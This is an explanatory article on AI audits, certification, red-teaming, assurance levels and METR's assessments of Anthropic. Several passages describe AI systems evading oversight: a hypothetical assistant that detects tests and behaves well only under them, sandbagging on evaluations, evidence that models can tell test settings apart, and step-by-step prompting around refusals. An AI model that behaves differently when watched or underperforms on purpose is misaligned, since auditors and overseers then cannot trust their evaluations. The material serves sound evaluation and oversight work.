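# Third-party audits and voluntary safety assessments of AI: what they involve, their legal effect and the credibility they earn

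## What are AI audits and voluntary safety assessments?

An AI audit checks a company's claims or practices against stated criteria. In a third-party audit, an organization that neither builds nor buys the AI system conducts the check. A voluntary safety assessment is any safety review that no law requires, whether the company does it itself or invites an outsider to do it. The two categories overlap because a company can volunteer for a third-party audit.

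According to *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023), research on auditing AI took off in 2014 and draws on three older practices: IT audits of how a firm develops software, technical testing by computer scientists, and the certification of consumer products. A market for this work has since developed. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies offering AI assurance services in Britain in 2024, worth about £1 billion a year to the economy, though independent third-party firms made up a fairly small part of that. The terminology is still unsettled, and Bogen (2025) complained in *Assessing AI* that people use "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably and that the words risk losing their meaning.

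### One product, several kinds of check

Suppose a small software company sells pharmacies a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines. It built the chatbot on a model licensed from a frontier developer, one of the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI. The company promises pharmacies that the chatbot never recommends a dose above the one on the label and never reveals one customer's prescriptions to another.

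An *evaluation* is a test of what the system can or will do. For example, someone asks the chatbot 2,000 dosing questions and counts the wrong answers. The resulting error rate does not by itself show whether the product is good enough to sell.

*Red-teaming* is testing by simulated attack. Testers pose as customers and try to talk the chatbot into giving a dangerous dose or a neighbor's prescription. Bogen points out that such exercises can have two different aims. To discover harms nobody thought of, the company needs a broad mix of testers who are free to try anything, but to check whether a particular safeguard holds, it needs specialists following a protocol. If the specialists find no problems, that is only weak evidence that no unforeseen harm exists.

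The standard definition of an *audit* comes from ISO 19011, an international guideline quoted by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which describes a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering evidence and judging how far it satisfies the criteria. An auditor of the chatbot would first write down the criteria, which might be the two promises to pharmacies. The evaluation and the red-teaming would then serve as evidence. The auditor would check how the company obtained those results, read the complaint log, talk to staff and report whether the promises hold. NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, separates audits that only verify a company's claims from audits that examine the system regardless of those claims. The difference matters to a buyer because a company that promises very little can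 easily pass a claims-only audit.

*Certification* is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or organization meets a named standard. The software company might seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. That certificate would concern how the company runs its AI work, so it would not prove to a pharmacist that the doses are right. Certifiers and testing laboratories can themselves seek *accreditation*, for which an accreditation body examines whether they are competent and impartial.

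In a *self-assessment*, the company evaluates its own system and reports the results. For the chatbot, the report might be a web page giving the error rate. Frontier developers publish longer documents called system cards, which describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The company may run the same tests an outsider would, but it chooses the tests and decides which results to publish.

All of these are supposed to produce *assurance*, which NTIA ties to "justified confidence" that a system works as claimed. The UK government instead uses the word for the activity of measuring and communicating trustworthiness. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, borrow a contrast from accounting, in which an audit examines outcomes, usually after release and to find fault, while assurance also covers the process that produced them and aims at improvement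 along the way. They tried their method on two working products, a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and reported that it found problems specific to each. Their evidence is limited to these two cases and six expert interviews, and they say they assumed a link between a good process and a good outcome without testing it.

### Who does the checking

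ANSI classifies audits by the auditor's relationship to the company being audited. In a first-party audit, an organization examines itself or has outside consultants do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, a customer examines its supplier, as when a pharmacy chain sends its own engineers to test a vendor's chatbot before signing a contract. A third-party audit comes from an independent organization with no direct relationship to the customer or the supplier.

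Writers on AI policy often draw the lines differently. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) classes an assessor as second-party if it has a contract with the company under review, and as third-party only if it has no such contract. An audit firm that the software company hires and pays is therefore a second party under this definition. Most certifiers would call the same firm a third party because it neither builds nor buys the chatbot. This is the ordinary commercial sense of the term, which ISO-style certification follows, and it doesn't depend on whether the fee influences the firm's judgment.

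Neither label is a good guide to how independent the checker was. Bogen suggests looking at who chose the systems and the questions, who controls publication, and whether the checker hopes for more work from the same client. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has worked closely with developers on evaluations, but Bogen reports that METR itself has warned against treating that work as meaningful oversight.

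Some outsiders are brought in to help with a developer's work rather than to check its claims. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body for frontier developers, lists "supplementation" among the uses of third-party assessors, meaning that a developer brings in specialists because it lacks the expertise or the staff during a busy period of testing. That can make a product safer, but it is closer to hiring help than to submitting to an audit. Buck's *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* makes a related distinction between outsiders who generate new facts, for instance by running tests for dangerous capabilities, and outsiders who weigh the evidence a company has already gathered. These tasks require different skills, so a good penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems) may be no use at judging a company's overall argument that its model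 is safe.

### Model, application, organization

An auditor of the chatbot must also choose what to examine. Mökander and colleagues propose three layers of audit. A model audit examines the underlying language model's training data, limitations and performance on standard tests before anyone has built a product on it. An application audit examines the finished chatbot, with its instructions, its connection to the prescription database and its actual users. A governance audit examines the organization, including who may delay a release and how complaints are handled.

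Each layer of auditing misses some problems. If the chatbot leaks prescriptions because of a faulty database link, an audit of the language model will not find the fault. If the language model learned bad dosing advice in training, the frontier developer is better placed to correct it than the software company is. A well-run organization can still ship a bad product. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI (2024)* therefore has the layers share information, with records from applications going to the people who redesign the model, and the model's known limits going to whoever audits the application.

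Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audits should examine whole organizations. They call it an "abstraction error" to test one component and draw a conclusion about overall risk. A model that a frontier developer never releases can still cause harm if thieves steal it or staff use it carelessly inside the company, and a test of the public product would reveal neither risk. They add that an audit of a downstream company, such as the chatbot's maker, would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying frontier model.

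Audit findings can also go out of date because developers keep changing models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so a buyer needs to know which version the auditor examined.

### The information problem

The software company knows which questions it tried before settling on its test set, which failures it fixed, and which it chose not to fix. A pharmacy cannot easily learn any of this. The company also makes money if the pharmacy concludes that the chatbot is safe. Its assurance of safety is therefore weak evidence even when it is true, because a company with an unsafe chatbot would give the same assurance.

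Brundage and colleagues describe how what economists call adverse selection would work in frontier AI: careful developers pay for safety work, careless ones make similar claims at lower cost, and buyers who cannot tell them apart have no reason to pay the careful ones more. They also describe how managers with a launch date may press a company's safety team to narrow its review or sign off early. Even honest internal reviews can miss problems, because people in a close-knit team tend to keep doubts to themselves, and staff who built a system may not imagine how strangers will use it.

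Publishing more would help only up to a point, because some details are trade secrets, some would help attackers, and many mean nothing to a reader without training. Self-assessment also has strengths. Bogen notes that insiders can test more deeply, experiment with fixes, and leave records for others to examine later. But they cannot give a skeptic a reason to believe them. Brundage argues in *The Launch of AVERI*, a post announcing a nonprofit that promotes frontier audits, that this holds whether one regards AI as an ordinary technology or an unusually dangerous one.

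An outside assessor has less motive than the company to slant the findings, but tends to know less about the system unless the company shares its files. The UK government reports that companies withhold information from assessors because they fear exposing commercial secrets, put delivery first, or do not appreciate the risks of their own systems. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of frontier AI had only the access of an ordinary user. Even when a company does grant access, the auditor may have to keep the evidence secret and publish only a conclusion, so the public has to trust the auditor instead of the company.

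Some evidence suggests that outside testing helps. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by British and American government institutes that found safety problems which developers then fixed before release. But giving assessors access does not guarantee a sound test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

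### When a pass is informative

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to calculate exactly how much passing an assessment should change the probability that a product is safe. The calculation requires three numbers: the share of products that are safe to begin with, how often safe products pass, and how often unsafe ones pass.

P(safe | pass) = P(safe) × P(pass | safe) ÷ [P(safe) × P(pass | safe) + P(unsafe) × P(pass | unsafe)]

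In a hypothetical example, 800 of 1,000 products are safe. Safe products pass an audit 95% of the time and unsafe ones pass 70% of the time, so 760 safe products and 140 unsafe ones pass. A buyer can then be about 84% confident that a product that passed is safe (760 out of 900), compared with 80% without the audit. If a stricter audit still passed 760 safe products but only 20% of the unsafe ones, 40 unsafe products would pass and the buyer's confidence would rise to 95% (760 out of 800).

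| Safe before the check | Unsafe products that pass | Safe, given a pass | Safe, given a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 84% | 40% |
| 80% | 20% | 95% | 20% |
| 50% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| 50% | 20% | 83% | 6% |

Safe products pass 95% of the time in every row, so confidence after a pass depends almost entirely on the second column. Even if the lenient check passed every safe product, that confidence would rise only from 84% to 85%. A buyer needs to know how often a bad product would have passed, and a list of passed tests doesn't include that number.

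An unsafe product becomes more likely to pass if the product grows while the check stays the same size. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) applied the same formula to AI-written documents. They began with even odds that a document was reliable, gave each unreliable document two false claims, and had a checker sample five claims at random. With ten claims in the document, an unreliable one passed 22% of the time, and a pass raised confidence from 50% to 82%. With 80 claims, an unreliable one passed 88% of the time, and a pass raised confidence to only 53%. To get back to 80%, the checker had to examine 40 of the 80 claims. Bańka and Chudziak assumed that the checker samples blindly and never makes a mistake. A safety auditor can do better than this by checking where problems are likely, or worse by letting the company choose what to check.

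Another way is for the product to behave differently under test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this, with software that detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an AI example. It starts from even odds that a coding assistant has harmful aims, and supposes that a harmful one would write insecure code 1% of the time. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is harmful fall below 1 in 20,000. That figure assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in testing and in use. A harmful assistant that recognized every test could pass them all, and 1,000 passes would then leave the odds even.

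### Who relies on the result

Regulators, courts, business buyers, insurers and consumers all use AI audits and voluntary safety assessments, but they want to know different things. A regulator wants to know whether a specific version of a system meets a specific requirement and, if it doesn't, whether the evidence would support a penalty. Some laws, such as New York City's law on automated hiring tools, require companies to get an audit for this purpose.

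Courts usually get involved after someone has been hurt. In a negligence case, they consider what the company knew at the time and whether it took reasonable care. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help businesses show that care in advance, while the legal standard for AI remains unsettled. They are predicting how courts will reason and do not base this prediction on decided cases.

Business buyers want to compare vendors without running their own tests. The pharmacy chain, for example, wants to know whether this chatbot is safer than a competing one for the chain's intended use. Insurers need something closer to an estimate of how often the product will fail and how much the failures will cost. Some insurers have responded to the lack of such figures by excluding harms from AI altogether, and a bare "pass" would not help them much in setting premiums.

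Consumers will seldom read an audit report, and according to the UK government, the public cares as much about which organization did the checking as about how it was done. Consumers may therefore get most of their information from the auditor's name. Brundage and colleagues doubt that a single kind of audit could serve all such uses, since it would be too weak for some and needlessly burdensome for others. They propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence a given frontier audit supports.

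## How is a frontier AI developer audited?

There is no standard procedure yet. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually show outsiders non-public material under individually negotiated contracts, and the public rarely sees the terms. The developer can influence when the audit happens, what it covers and what is made public. A thorough audit would still follow roughly the same sequence. The two sides first agree on the claim to be assessed, the criteria, the scope and the auditor's access. The auditor then tests the model, reads the company's records and interviews its staff. The company responds, the auditor publishes a conclusion, and someone later checks whether it still holds.

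### The claim and the criteria

Suppose a developer claims that people without hacking skills cannot use its new model to break into a company's network. An auditor cannot test this claim as it stands because it could mean two things. If the developer means that the model lacks the skill to help, the auditor should test it with its safeguards switched off. If it means that the safeguards stop such people from using the model's skill, the auditor should leave them on and try to get around them.

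The auditor also has to decide what would count against the claim. The claim might fail, for example, if anyone in a group of 20 volunteers with ordinary office computer skills takes control of a practice network within 40 hours of working with the model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set such measures themselves instead of accepting the company's, and to compare the company's conduct with its own published safety policy, the law and good industry practice. A developer could therefore pass the volunteer test and still get a poor report, for example because it released the model before its own security team had seen the results.

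### The scope

A frontier developer runs many systems at once, including the public product, versions for particular customers, research models and internal tools with wider permissions than any customer gets. Brundage and colleagues call judging a whole company by one component an "abstraction error" and distinguish four kinds.

The auditor may examine the safest system and miss a riskier one, such as an internal version with no filter on hacking requests. The company may change a filter or connect a new tool after the test. Parts that are safe on their own may also be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses to plan a break-in might carry out every step of one if a separate program gives it the steps one at a time. A company can also protect its public service well but leave the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) open to theft. A thief could then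 run the model without the safeguards that the auditor tested.

An auditor with a few weeks cannot cover all of this, so the scope should name the systems and versions under review, and the conclusion should cover only those.

### What different kinds of access can establish

A written agreement sets out what the auditors may see, how they may use and store it, and when the company may end their access. To reduce the risk of leaks, a company can issue monitored laptops, have auditors work in its offices, or show different secrets to different reviewers. Companies already take similar steps when a possible buyer inspects their records. A secure testing environment can also keep the auditor's test questions secret, so that the developer can't train its model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, has worked with Anthropic and the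 UK AI Security Institute to try an arrangement that protects both sides' secrets, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

With only an ordinary account and the company's published documents, an assessor can prove that a safeguard fails with one successful attack, but proving that it works is much harder. If a request gets a refusal, the assessor cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill, was trained to refuse, or never received the request because a filter blocked it. The assessor also cannot test unreleased models, and published results seldom include the exact test conditions.

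An auditor with deeper access to the model can answer some of these questions. Auditors call access "black-box" if they see only the model's inputs and outputs, "white-box" if they can inspect everything inside it, and "gray-box" if it falls in between. A developer that grants only black-box access can still let the auditor compare several versions of the model, turn filters on and off, and read the chain of thought, which is the working a model writes out before it answers. It can also supply a "helpful-only" version that it has not trained to refuse. If that version cannot help the volunteers break in, the developer has good evidence that the model lacks the skill. If it can, the claim depends entirely on the safeguards. An auditor with the weights can also retrain the model on hacking tasks, or examine its internal activity for signs of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance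 on a test.

An auditor needs the company's internal records to learn how it behaves. The auditor can check decision logs to see whether managers followed the release procedure, and incident reports to see whether the safeguards have failed before. Rerunning a sample of the company's own tests can show whether it published only the flattering results. An auditor can also compare the company's total computing use with its list of training runs, since a large unexplained amount might mean it trained a model it did not mention.

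All these records come from the company, which could leave some out. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses a request without justification, as financial auditors do when a client withholds its books.

### Testing the model

The Frontier Model Forum divides outside assessment into three functions. *Confirmation* means checking the developer's own tests and reasoning. *Robustness* means examining the same safety claim with methods the assessor chooses, including simulated attacks. *Supplementation* means lending the developer expertise or staff.

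For the hacking claim, an assessor doing confirmation might rerun the company's break-in exercises with the same prompts and scoring. The Forum reports that such reruns often reveal subtle problems, such as programming errors, biased scoring or results that change with small differences in wording. An assessor can also ask whether the exercise measures the right thing. Many cybersecurity tests are "capture the flag" games, in which the player hunts for hidden text in a deliberately weak system, and a high score may reflect skill at puzzles more than the ability to attack real networks. An assessor doing robustness work would build a new practice network instead of using the company's exercises.

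The choice affects what a buyer or regulator can conclude. Confirmation can establish that a company ran its chosen test properly and read the results fairly, but a company that chose a narrow test could get a narrow result confirmed. The Forum presents these categories as a description of its members' practices and does not require the use of any of them.

Results also depend heavily on the tools, computing power and number of attempts that testers give the model. The tools usually include a *scaffold*, software that lets the model run commands, keep notes and try again after a mistake. Suppose a model breaks into the practice network on 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. One assessor could accurately report a success rate of 5% and another 92% for the same model on the same task, and the higher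 figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can tell when a break-in has worked.

A weak scaffold or a small budget can make a dangerous model look harmless, while automatic scoring can make a model look more capable than it is. A March 2026 research update in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the automatic checks in SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI agents repair real software. A useful audit result therefore has to include the model version, the tools, the number of attempts, the spending limit and the method of scoring, so that readers can tell whether a low score reflects the model or the tester's budget.

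### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose testers now switch the safeguards on and ask the model 300 times for working help with a break-in. It never gives any. If the safeguards really fail at a rate *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is:

P(no failures in 300 trials) = (1 − p)³⁰⁰

Safeguards that fail on 1% of requests would handle all 300 correctly about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). An auditor who sees no failures in 300 requests can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower rates.

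| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300 trials |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

Dividing three by the number of trials without a failure gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 failure-free trials. Even small failure rates matter for a widely used model. If people made a million requests that the safeguards should block, and the safeguards failed on 0.5%, the model would help 5,000 times.

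The calculation also assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the requests the model will face in use. Testers often break that assumption without noticing. If they think of ten strategies and reword each one 30 times, they have 300 trials, but the rewordings of a strategy may all succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the 300 trials are only as informative as ten, and ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 26%.

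Real attackers cause a bigger problem because they change their methods. Someone who fails can try something different, and someone who finds a prompt that works can post it for others to copy. Among the people who copy it, the failure rate might be close to 100%, even though it was zero across the testers' 300 requests. No formula can extend the test results to a method that the testers never tried.

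The inference also fails if the model can tell that it is being tested, like the coding assistant that Kovařík and colleagues imagined, and running more trials does not help. Some evidence suggests that models can pick up the necessary clues. In a study that METR published in November 2026, Girit, Hariharan and Shor looked at 19 tests of whether models behave as intended and 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. The study does not show that any model changed its behavior as a result, but an auditor cannot assume that a model behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, as the 1% figure requires. The auditor therefore needs other evidence, such as the model's internal activity or records of its conduct in real use.

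### Records and interviews

A developer's safety argument usually starts with test results, adds assumptions about attackers and safeguards, and ends with a decision to release. The auditor checks whether the evidence supports each step. The Frontier Model Forum lists common faults, including treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, citing only favorable results, and assuming that attackers will miss simple tricks.

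Documents describe how a process should work, and interviews help the auditor learn how it works in practice. A release checklist may carry the security team's approval, for example, but only the team can tell the auditor whether it had two weeks or an hour to read the results. Brundage and colleagues suggest asking who wrote each document and what incentives the writer had, since the answers help an auditor judge how far to trust the document.

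METR (2026) found a weak argument of this kind when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR criticized the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

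METR thought Anthropic was right about the risk but had failed to demonstrate it, a distinction that a simple pass or fail would have hidden. The reviewers also did not see all of the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that the report relied substantially on non-public material, some of which METR had seen through other work with the company, and that METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out.

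### The developer's response, the conclusion and follow-up

Before publication, the company can normally correct factual errors and ask for secrets to be removed. If it also fixes problems, the auditor must state whether the conclusion applies to the system before or after the fixes. Brundage and colleagues accept this exchange as fair to the company as long as it doesn't let the company influence the conclusion.

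Auditors and developers handle confidential information in different ways. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, an entry on a link aggregator, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence would appear in the public report. In an earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI, METR (2026) examined the company's redactions one by one. Anthropic had attributed four of the five to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR had minor objections to two of these labels but thought that disclosure would have harmed Anthropic to some extent in all five cases without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk.

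An auditor's conclusion should be no broader than the work behind it. For the hacking claim, the auditor might conclude that 20 volunteers using a named version of the model with stated tools failed to break into one practice network in 40 hours. That result would not support the much broader claim that "the model is safe from misuse by hackers".

How an auditor follows up depends on how quickly the subject of the review changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-moving matters such as safety culture in depth once or twice a year, adding reviews after a major release or incident, and monitoring the deployed system automatically. Auditors should also state what would make a conclusion expire, such as a change to the filters. METR's follow-up on the February report was more limited. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it published a review of the original and another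 of the expected revision, and said it would write again if the final version changed its opinion.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same favorable conclusion after very different amounts of work. Each of the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 therefore specifies how long an audit typically takes, how much access the auditors have and how much confidence the audit provides.

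| Level | Duration | Typical access | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, with filters on and off; limited internal information about it | The auditor found no glaring problems in that system but relied heavily on the company's statements |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access; samples of logs and training data; decision and incident records; interviews across departments | The auditor relied mainly on direct evidence, and could catch carelessness or cherry-picked results but probably not careful fraud |
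| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | The conclusion is very likely true, though extremely sophisticated deception could escape |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's computing; hardware checks; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | The conclusion should hold even if a well-funded company is trying hard to cheat |

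The levels measure confidence in an audit's conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is favorable. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues concede that work at the lowest level, AAL-1, would not meet the definition of an audit in some other industries, but they include it because it still adds something to self-assessment.

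The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-2, an auditor assumes that the company is not actively lying and that the parts of the business under review resemble the rest. An audit at this level can catch a careless company but not one that keeps a second, undisclosed model, because the auditor would not know to sample it. AAL-3 is supposed to close most of that gap by giving the auditor a continuous view of training runs and computing use. At AAL-4, the auditor treats even the monitoring equipment as something the company might have tampered with. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's claims.

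They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. As an illustration, they suggest that the most advanced developers could include any company that produced a system within the past year that was no more than three months behind the best. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two higher levels. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

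### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in the second half of 2026 is a detailed example of what a developer and an outside evaluator have managed so far. (The nonprofit has also tested OpenAI's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents.) METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from AI helping with the research. Faster progress matters for safety because it leaves less time to find problems in one model before the next arrives.

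METR's work ran from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it took about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 staff interviews. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR saw internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and had more access than it had expected. Anthropic could still refuse individual requests. METR controlled its methods and conclusions. It neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

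On October 15, two weeks before the work ended, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Because the announcement came late in the work, those terms may not have applied from the start.

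METR's study resembles AAL-2 in its duration, records and interviews. But METR studied the speed of development and did not test the models, so a customer could not learn from its findings whether Anthropic's safeguards work.

METR's main measurement compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so the comparison could include models the company never released. After October 2025, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny reports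 that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. One possible reason is that the earlier scores had understated Anthropic's progress, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

METR also considered informal polls on the company's chat system, in which staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave the polls little weight. An engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run, and many quick experiments lead nowhere.

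Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speedup. Chan and Huamani (2026) add in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI, as METR understood it, could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

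The public cannot check much of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold details that could speed up other developers. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions, disclose that redactions had occurred, and list the kinds of evidence affected. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". The estimate of "about twice as fast" is thus partly a measurement and partly the opinion of a small group who saw material that others cannot.

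METR disagreed with Anthropic more directly about the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to Chan and Huamani, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

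In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. People who read only the public report could not have known how close the private estimate was to two.

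Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the size of the speedup was hard to determine precisely. Brinsa reports that he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories move faster.

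## What do certificates and bias audits of AI products check?

Most companies that sell or use AI do not train frontier models, and few could arrange anything like METR's work at Anthropic. They can choose from several more routine checks, and sometimes a law requires one. *AI assessments*, a paper by the accountancy body ACCA and EY, which sells such assessments, groups these checks into governance assessments of a company's policies and staff, conformity assessments against a law or standard, and performance assessments of what a system does.

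### ISO/IEC 42001 certification

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires a company to have a management system, which consists of the policies, roles and procedures it uses to develop, buy and run AI. To get a certificate, the maker of the pharmacy chatbot first decides which parts of its business the system will cover. It then lists the risks, assesses how the chatbot could affect customers, and chooses controls to deal with what it finds. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls for areas such as data quality, record-keeping and what to tell users, and the company must justify leaving any out. It must also audit itself and have senior managers review the results.

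The certifier's auditors then work in two stages. They first read the company's documents to see whether it is ready. Later they interview staff and sample records to check whether the company does what its documents describe. If the company requires a pharmacist to approve every change to the dosing answers, the auditors might pick ten changes and look for ten approvals. Three missing approvals would count as a nonconformity, which the company would have to correct. But if the pharmacist had approved all ten changes and two were wrong, the auditors could easily miss the errors, because their job is to check the approval process, not to recalculate doses.

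The certificate therefore does not prove that a given model is safe, although the standard does require the company to test its systems and monitor them in use. The company decides what error rate is acceptable, and the auditors check that it set a rate, measured the errors and acted on the results. Two certified companies could therefore sell chatbots with very different error rates. The company should also have considered misuse, such as a customer trying to get at a neighbor's prescriptions, but the auditors do not have to try this themselves.

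A buyer should also read the scope printed on the certificate. If the scope covers only the company's internal office software, the certificate doesn't apply to the chatbot.

ISO writes standards but leaves certification to independent firms, which can seek accreditation. In the United States, ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* lists two main standards that a certifier must meet to be accredited. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of all management systems and, among other things, bars them from consulting on a system they certify. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for AI. *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems*, from the British standards body BSI, explains that ISO/IEC 42006 specifies the expertise a certifier's staff need because this is a "new certification market". India's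 accreditation body has added the same requirements to its assessors' checklist, as NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) shows. An unaccredited firm can still sell a certificate, so a buyer should check that it names an accreditation body as well as the certifier.

A certificate normally lasts three years. The auditors return at least once each calendar year for a surveillance audit, to examine part of the management system, review complaints and check that the company has fixed earlier problems. They do a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), a summary of the rules for certifiers, also lists special audits and procedures for suspending or withdrawing a certificate.

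The auditors don't monitor the chatbot between these visits. If the frontier developer replaces the underlying model in March and the auditors come in November, customers will have used the changed chatbot for eight months. The auditors would then check whether the company reviewed the change as its own procedures require, but they would probably not run tests comparing the old and new versions.

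The price of certification depends mostly on how many days the auditors need. That number rises with the number of people working in the certified part of the business and the complexity of its AI. ISO/IEC 42006 has an annex on how to calculate it. A ten-person software company should pay far less than a bank for the same kind of certificate.

### Self-assessment against the NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is free and voluntary, and a company can apply as much or as little of it as it likes. Its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. For the chatbot, Govern would include deciding who may stop a release. Under Map, the company would work out who will use the product and what could go wrong, such as a parent asking about a dose for a child.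 Measure would include the 2,000 dosing questions, and Manage would cover what the company does about the wrong answers. NIST's 2024 supplement for generative AI adds twelve risks, including false statements that a model makes with confidence and leaks of personal data.

NIST does not certify companies under its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), so a company that advertises itself as "NIST AI RMF certified" has either bought a private firm's assessment or made up the title. The framework also has no pass mark. A company can honestly report that it "uses the NIST framework" after a two-hour meeting or a year of testing, and a buyer has to ask for its records to tell which. Those records may also matter in court, because some state laws tie a legal defense to following the framework.

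The framework can change with the government's priorities. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from it. A self-assessment should therefore name the version the company used.

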